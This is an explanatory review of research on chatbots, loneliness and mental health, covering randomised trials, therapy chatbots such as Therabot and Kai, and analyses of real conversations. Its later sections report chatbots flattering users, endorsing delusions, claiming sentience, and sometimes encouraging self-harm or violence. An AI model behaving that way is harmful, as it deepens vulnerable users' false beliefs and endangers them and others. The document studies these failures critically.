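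The earlier analysis adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the engaging voice keeps ordinary people talking for longer but has no effect on loneliness. Among people who talked for ten hours, the text group would then be mostly unusually lonely people, who had their own reasons to stay, while the engaging-voice group would include many ordinary people. The engaging voice would appear to protect people from loneliness. This could have happened in the trial, because the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

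Dropout is another reason for caution. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that they stayed balanced. The study also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the results miss any change in either during the first few days.

### People who used ChatGPT more did worse

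Whatever their assigned condition, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer, and the changes were clearest in the heaviest tenth of users.

Nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT for longer, so this doesn't show that longer use harmed them. Someone who goes through a breakup in week two may both talk to ChatGPT every evening and see fewer people, even if ChatGPT has no effect or helps.

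Phang and colleagues found that people who were less social at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). People who used it more tended to become less social (r = −0.217, so use accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people changed). But people who were less social at the start tended to become slightly more social, probably because extreme scores usually drift back towards the average.

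The third correlation rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavy users differed from the others only in being less social to begin with. If that were true, they should have improved, but they got worse. Something that changed during the month must explain the decline, either the chatbot or something else in their lives.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, which Phang and colleagues list among the things they would change. On average, participants finished the month less lonely but also less social than they began. ChatGPT may have caused both changes, one or neither. People might have signed up when they were lonely and felt better a month later anyway, or the time of year might have affected how often they saw friends. Comparing participants with a group that filled in the same questionnaires but had no chatbot would help separate ChatGPT's effects from changes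 that would have happened anyway.

### A few people have most of the emotional conversations

OpenAI also studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Phang and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3 million conversations, with no human reading them. They prompted the model to judge, for instance, whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of the voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

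Most of the roughly 6,000 power users in the detailed analysis rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a small number of people. Over time, these signs stayed level or declined in most power users but increased in a minority.

OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey that asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". Only a minority agreed, even among power users. People who agreed also had more emotional conversations, so the classifiers seem to detect real emotional use. But the survey was a voluntary pop-up, and the conversation data can't show whether someone's emotional use increased because of the chatbot or because of something else, such as a bereavement.

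In the project's sample of ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, where participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, there was no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. The difference in ordinary use apparently arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

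If any harm falls mainly on the heaviest emotional users, it will be hard to detect in a trial of ordinary people. A group of 109 contains about 11 people from the top tenth of users, and even a large change in those 11 has little effect on the group's average.

### Word games, a journal and a fellow student

Other trials have compared chatbot users with people who did not use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported greater effects on their relationships, but the researchers did not experimentally vary how humanlike it seemed.

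In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people gave up AI assistants for 14 days and became less lonely. This seems to conflict with the other trial's result, but the two tested different changes. Zhao and colleagues took a work tool away from people who already relied on it, while the other trial gave people an AI companion for ten minutes a day.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first semester at a Canadian university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about their day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and did not judge.

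Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9%. Students who texted the chatbot Sam were about as lonely at the end as those who wrote a sentence a day. The result surprised the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, who said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had thought AI might help as much as a fellow student.

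According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the chat logs showed more empathy and engagement from the chatbot Sam than from the human partners, so a lack of sympathy does not explain why Sam failed. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that giving support matters as well as getting it. A fellow student can also invite you to a party, and by the end, a third of the students in the human group had exchanged contact details.

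The comparison favoured the human partners in one way, because each pair met briefly in person before texting. The students were also not very lonely at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are severely isolated. With about 100 students per group, it could easily have missed a small benefit from Sam. The word-game trial could just as easily have missed a small effect, since both trials had a good chance of detecting only effects of about d = 0.4 or more.

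This evidence is still useful to a university that wants its new students to be less lonely, because pairing them up helped and costs little. It is less useful to someone who has nobody to text at three in the morning and who, without the chatbot, might have no company.

### A year of surveys

No experiment described so far lasted longer than four weeks. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. It examined whether changes in social chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness.

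The researchers found some evidence that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other, but with different measures. When people increased their use of chatbots for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

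This suggests a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, but the evidence for each half of the circle comes from a different questionnaire. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be slow to show a change. Or chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel without affecting how connected they are to others. The single-question result may also be a fluke, and the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

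The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) was less cautious, reporting "a pretty clear no" on whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely. A panel survey can't settle that question. The researchers tracked major life events, but that doesn't account for someone who starts talking to a chatbot as part of slowly drifting away from their friends.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a similar pattern among users of AI companions. Those who confided more in the chatbot tended to be worse off, although confiding in people is usually associated with feeling better. But people tend to confide more when something is troubling them, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

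### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial twice the size of Fang and colleagues', with more precise control over the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, instead of giving it written instructions. Adding a pattern of numbers called a steering vector made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B joke, express emotions, talk about itself and show an interest in the relationship. Subtracting the pattern made the model formal and cold. The researchers could set the strength anywhere from −1 to +1, and they used five settings.

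In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (emotional and personal matters, or British policy debates) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions with those who used relationship-avoiding versions. The first five rows are in points out of 100.

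| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How helpful it was | no detectable difference |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | no detectable difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | no detectable difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

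Both health results are null, but they are unusually informative because their confidence intervals are narrow. The 95% interval is −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. A month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one therefore made almost no difference to the average person's loneliness.

But the warm chatbots did make people more attached. Fang and colleagues found no such effect when they compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. Kirk and colleagues had more participants, far fewer dropped out, and their chatbots probably differed more from each other. They also asked about milder feelings, such as sadness when a conversation ended, which ordinary users are more likely to have than the signs of dependence in Fang and colleagues' questionnaire.

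Participants came to like the warm chatbots less over time. In the first session, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood and were sadder at the end of conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", which also happens in some addictions.

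The researchers sorted participants into four profiles by whether each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. They treat wanting the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependency forming, and 23.0% of participants fit that profile. If ratings had changed at random, about 25% would have landed in each profile, so the comparison between chatbots is more meaningful. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this profile. Among people who also talked about emotional matters, it was about one more for every 11.

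Attachment and engagement peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and fell at +1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were generally more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. If that trend has continued, ordinary chatbots may now be close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

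Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed emotional matters every weekday were no better off. People who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations), which doesn't quite fit the paper's conclusion that a month of AI use brought no discernible benefit. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

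In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Talking about feelings with a general-purpose model every day did not seem worthwhile. Trials of chatbots built for treatment, which follow a therapeutic method, are a separate matter.

### Relief in the evening and loneliness a month later

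Several experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did, and about as much as talking to another person. In another study, which lasted seven days and included a control group, loneliness kept falling after conversations throughout the week.

These results can be true even if chatbots do nothing for loneliness in the long run. Imagine a woman who rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 every evening. Her rating falls to 4 after she talks to a chatbot, but it is back at 6 by the next evening. A study that surveys her before and after each conversation will find a two-point improvement every day, while one that surveys her on the first and last day of the month, before she opens the chatbot, will find no change.

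Two of the longer trials found roughly this pattern within the same people. Students who texted Sam reported less negative mood but were no less lonely after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not extend to their emotional or social health.

The studies also compared chatbots with very different things:

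| Study | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | one session to seven days | videos, another person or no chatbot | lower just after conversations |
| Li and colleagues | two weeks | a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | higher than with the student, same as with the journal |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | three weeks | word games | no detectable difference |
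| Fang and colleagues | four weeks | other versions of ChatGPT | no detectable difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | four weeks | colder versions of the same model | no detectable difference |
| Folk and Dunn | twelve months | changes in people's own use | more use came before more isolation, on one of two measures |

A chatbot matched a human partner in a single session but not over two weeks. This may be because a chatbot and a stranger can both offer a pleasant conversation in one session, but a fellow student you text for two weeks may become a friend.

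Studies without a comparison group are the hardest to interpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, found that people were less lonely after two weeks with a social chatbot, but everyone in the study used one. Fang and colleagues' participants also became less lonely on average. We can't tell how much of either improvement would have happened anyway.

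In the seven-day study, people who sent more messages felt more relief from loneliness, but in Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier after four weeks. People in both studies chose how much to talk, so their feelings may have affected their use rather than the other way around. Someone enjoying a conversation will keep typing, and someone having a bad month may keep coming back. To find out whether use itself changes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to different amounts of use, including none, and follow them for much longer than a month.

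## Chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety

Treatment trials provide the strongest evidence that a chatbot can improve someone's mental state over several weeks. They recruit people with symptoms and usually give them a chatbot that follows a therapeutic method, whereas most companionship trials studied people who were not ill and looked for changes in loneliness.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of such a chatbot. It tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States had been developing since 2019. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. At the start, 142 participants had significant symptoms of depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised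 anxiety, and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many belonged to more than one group.

### How the researchers trained and supervised Therabot

Therabot used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), experts wrote simulated CBT conversations between therapists and patients to train it. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's leaders, told Crisis Now that the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models that are now several generations old.

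Therabot prompted participants to chat every day for four weeks. The prompts then stopped, but participants could keep using it for another four weeks. On average, they sent 260 messages and used it on 24 days. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out.

Staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for instance when it had given medical advice. That is about one correction for every eight participants, or every 2,100 messages they sent. The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by staff, and can't show how people would have done if nobody had corrected it.

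### Symptoms after four and eight weeks

Participants rated their own symptoms. For depression, they used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often they had had nine symptoms in the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. The effect sizes in the table compare Therabot with the waiting list.

| | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: average fall with Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
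| Depression: average fall on the waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Depression: difference | 3.50 points | 3.71 points |
| Anxiety: d (95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns: d (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

For depression, dividing each difference by the standard deviation of people's changes (about 6 points) gives an effect size (d) of about 0.6 at both times. The researchers may have calculated the other effect sizes differently, so depression did not necessarily improve less than anxiety. By convention, these effects are medium to large, but the wide intervals leave their true size uncertain.

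Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms among Therabot users fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These percentages don't measure how much of the improvement Therabot caused. People on the waiting list also became less depressed, and by eight weeks their average improvement was more than half that of Therabot users.

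The eight-week result also doesn't show that the benefit lasts after people stop, because they could still use Therabot until then.

### What a waiting list can and cannot show

A waiting-list group lets researchers measure how much people improve without the treatment, which Fang and colleagues could not do in their trial of ChatGPT. But comparing the two groups can't show why the treated group did better.

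Therabot users had daily check-ins and knew they were getting a new treatment. Either could improve their mood, or at least their questionnaire answers. People on a waiting list may also put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

An active comparison gives the other group some of the same benefits, so it usually produces a smaller difference than a waiting list does. Suppose depression scores fall by 3 points with time alone, by another point because of regular attention and hope, and by another 2.5 because of the therapy itself. The chatbot would then beat a waiting list by 3.5 points, but an equally engaging program without therapy by only 2.5.

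*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression compared with little or no treatment (g = 0.41, from three comparisons) but had no reliable advantage over other conversational programs. The second result comes from only two comparisons, and its confidence interval ranges from a moderate advantage for the chatbots to a large disadvantage.

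### Kai, group therapy and a waiting list

In a larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) studied 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025. For 12 weeks, students used a chatbot called Kai, attended weekly 90-minute group therapy led by licensed psychologists, or stayed on a waiting list. Kai works through ordinary messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations and offers short exercises based on CBT and related methods.

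After 12 weeks, students using the chatbot Kai scored about 2.2 points lower for anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than students in group therapy or on a waiting list. They scored 2.0 points lower for depression than the waiting-list group, but HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports no difference in depression between the Kai and therapy groups after adjustment. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in all three groups.

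Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety in this trial, so Kai's advantage over group therapy is no more impressive than an advantage over no treatment. Shoshani suggests that weekly sessions may not have been enough for students living through a long period of national stress. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which may be a harder test.

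Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% no longer had them after using Kai, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The gap is surprisingly wide, given that average scores differ by only about two points. Many of these students may have started just above the cut-off, where a small improvement counts as recovery, or the more anxious students may have benefited more than the rest.

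Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, adds that students reported their own symptoms and that many had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. Those who responded still showed gains in well-being. Students who had used Kai also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may no longer have needed it, or Kai may have replaced treatment that would have helped them more.

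### ChatGPT and a PDF workbook as comparisons

If a specialised chatbot works because of its therapeutic method, it should do better than an ordinary one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 147 adults over three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that guides people towards small, practical steps. Another group had nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

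Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by almost the same amount compared with no chatbot (d = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). But neither had a detectable effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, so even the benefit for depression is uncertain.

The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about d = 0.55 or larger. ChatMind users were also less likely to complete all their sessions (39% against 62%), which may have hidden a benefit of ChatMind's method.

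The researchers reported no adverse events, but only 104 people used a chatbot, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either an AI app or PDF workbooks containing standard CBT material for six weeks. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups.

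Limbic, which makes the app and helped run the trial, emphasises that people who used the app's personalised features improved more. But those people chose to use them, and may have been more motivated or already recovering. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and gives little reason to expect that spending longer with an app will by itself make people less depressed. The app caused no increase in adverse events.

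### What the pooled trials show

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 randomised trials. On average, chatbots reduced depression (g = 0.31) and anxiety (g = 0.28). An effect of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 59% of the time.

Only eight of the 39 trials used generative chatbots like Therabot. The rest used older chatbots that choose from stored replies. The generative trials alone did not show a statistically significant effect, possibly because there were so few. The reviewers judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants usually knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. There were also signs that trials finding little benefit for depression had gone unpublished.

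Chatbots reduced depression most among people with a diagnosis or clinically significant symptoms (g = 0.64), less among people with milder symptoms (0.34), and hardly at all among everyone else (0.07). This may help explain why trials of ordinary users, such as Kirk and colleagues', found almost no effect on emotional health, since people who aren't depressed have little room to improve. Sohn and colleagues caution that extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, but this should happen in the comparison group too, so it can't easily explain why chatbot users improved more.

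In this review, the type of comparison group unexpectedly made no significant difference, but the trials varied so much in other ways that a real difference could have been hard to detect.

Evidence that these chatbots help is less consistent for anxiety than for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) found a benefit for depression (d = 0.40) but essentially none for anxiety (d = 0.03).

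### General-purpose chatbots as therapists

People who talk to an ordinary chatbot about their mental health may have much more serious problems than the participants in these trials. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and other models follow the standards expected of therapists. The models often expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded badly to serious symptoms, sometimes encouraging delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

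GPT-4o showed stigma in 38% of test cases and Meta's largest Llama model in 75%, according to *Investigations Warn of Psychosis-Like Behavior in Chatbots*. In another test, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges nearby. Nick Haber, who co-led the research, told a reporter that several models expressed sympathy and then listed the bridges, according to an article republished by Worldcrunch. A therapist should recognise the possible suicide risk and respond to that instead.

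These tests involved no users, so they show that the models can give dangerous answers, but not how often users receive them or what happens to those who do. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic relationship requires human qualities, such as having something at stake. Users of Therabot and Kai rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. This doesn't contradict the argument, because people can feel supported by a chatbot that has nothing at stake.

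Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages suggesting psychosis. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used, but not well enough to resolve the concern. According to a JAMA Network press release, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, so those who most need the better model may be the least able to pay for it.

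*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that a model's safety training can interfere with treatment. For example, prolonged exposure therapy asks patients to stay with a frightening memory until it becomes less distressing. A chatbot that quickly reassures them could undermine this, even if each reply seems kind and safe.

### How the trials differ from ordinary use

GPT-4o performed badly in Moore and colleagues' tests, but people who talked to it in Kuta and colleagues' trial became somewhat less depressed. The most likely explanation is that the studies concern different users. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and the students in the Kai trial had mild to moderate distress. A chatbot can help most people like these but still be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. Most cases of severe harm in real conversations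 involve people whom such trials would exclude or include only in very small numbers.

Therabot and Kai also had people ready to step in. Kai's support team is available day and night, and EurekAlert! reports that the system alerts the team when it detects acute distress or risk. ChatMind only directed users in crisis to helplines, and Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's built-in protections. None of these trials randomly assigned people to a supervised or unsupervised version of the same chatbot, so we don't know how much supervision contributed to safety. Other trials add little evidence, because 23 of the 39 in Sohn and colleagues' review reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events.

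It is also unclear how much the therapeutic method matters. The trial with ChatGPT suggests that talking regularly about problems may help even without a specialised chatbot, but its participants had a schedule and a fixed end date. Someone using ChatGPT at home may talk to it for hours every night, or only when they feel desperate.

The treatments lasted 3 to 12 weeks, and the benefits may not last much longer. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials in which the benefits for depression and anxiety peaked at around eight weeks. Three months after treatment, there was no substantial effect on either.

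## Delusions and crises in records of real conversations

Treatment trials usually exclude the people most at risk of severe harm, so researchers study such harm through records of past cases. Unlike chat logs, clinical records include diagnoses, and searching a whole hospital's files can show roughly how common a problem is among its patients. Lawsuits can make private transcripts and company documents public, but a complaint is one side's account until a court tests it. None of these records shows how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

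A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when the evidence contradicts it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Newspapers often use the term "AI psychosis", but many of the people they describe have no published diagnosis.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users.

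Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A third showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims, but the chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

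The logs contain 391,562 messages, almost half of them from two people. The paper's main percentages are averages of each participant's own rate, so these two don't dominate the results. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, the model behind an over-agreeable ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Another 12% were with GPT-5, too few to compare the two models.

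The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what a message might contain. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and rated how well each label fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. A message usually needed a score of 7 to get a label, or 9 if the label concerned self-harm or violence. To check the results, people labelled 560 items themselves. Gemini missed little, but people confirmed only 183 of the 299 items it had flagged.

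| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Flagged items that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or is conscious | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

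The result for claims of feelings or consciousness is fairly reliable. Such claims appeared in all but one of the logs. The result for grand significance is much less reliable. If the checked sample is typical, the true share is nearer 12% than 37.5%. The overall rate of sycophancy is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

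The chatbots' messages endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users' messages expressed them. The chatbots didn't necessarily start the delusions, since a user can introduce an idea in one message and then ask short questions about it while the chatbot elaborates for fifty replies. Some of the same researchers are studying separately whether the user or the chatbot tends to develop these beliefs further.

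When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was an estimated 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. However, that comparison adjusts only for how far into the conversation the message came, not for differences between users. If people who like romantic role-play also tend to have longer conversations, the same pattern would appear even if romantic messages had no effect on length.

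### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

Gemini flagged 81 messages in which users seemed to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 133 in which they seemed to express violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all of these and confirmed 69 of the messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 of those about violence. They then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next three messages.

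| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouraging violence instead of 33.3%. This is probably a slip, because 16.7% is the figure for discouraging violence and the introduction gives the figure for encouraging it as "a third of cases".

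The figures for encouragement are less certain than they look. The researchers checked all the users' messages but only a sample of the chatbots' replies. In that sample, people confirmed three of the ten replies that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten it had flagged as facilitating violence. The 9.9% represents about seven cases, and about two of those would be real if only three in ten flags are right. However, flags on replies that come straight after a suicidal message may be more accurate than average, because the context makes the subject clearer.

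Most of these messages also came from very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The percentages therefore describe how chatbots responded to a handful of users and may not apply to others.

One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, carry it out with her beside him. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs are proof that these exchanges took place, but not of what the users would have done if the chatbots had replied differently.

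### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis?

The 19 logs can't show how common such conversations are, but companies can search all their users' messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the rates of three kinds of warning sign. The company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University. The last column of the table multiplies OpenAI's rates by that number.

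| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first head count is 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000. Adding the three rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs.

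OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these numbers a lot because the signs are rare. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system finds them all. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the other users, that adds about 500 people per million. The measured rate would then be 700 per million, or 0.07%, while the true total across all users would be 160,000 people. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them indirectly, which would make the estimate too low.

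Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic, manic or suicidal in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. The 560,000 could include people whose mania started before they used ChatGPT and people whom it persuaded to see a doctor. Researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it to find out whether it adds to the total.

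OpenAI published these figures alongside an update to GPT-5. The company estimated that the new version broke its guidelines 65% less often than the August version in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. When clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations of this kind, they found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o. Both results describe ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users fared better.

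### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Anthropic looked for a wider range of problems in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to believe something false, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so nobody had to read users' messages.

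Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common of the three problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The category includes conversations in which Claude made something up as well as ones in which it confirmed a delusion, so the 0.076% figure is not a rate of delusions.

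The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). If a person rated a conversation moderate and the classifier rated it severe, that would count as agreement, even though the main result is about severe cases alone.

Claude rarely invented a false belief by itself. More often, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the answer. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

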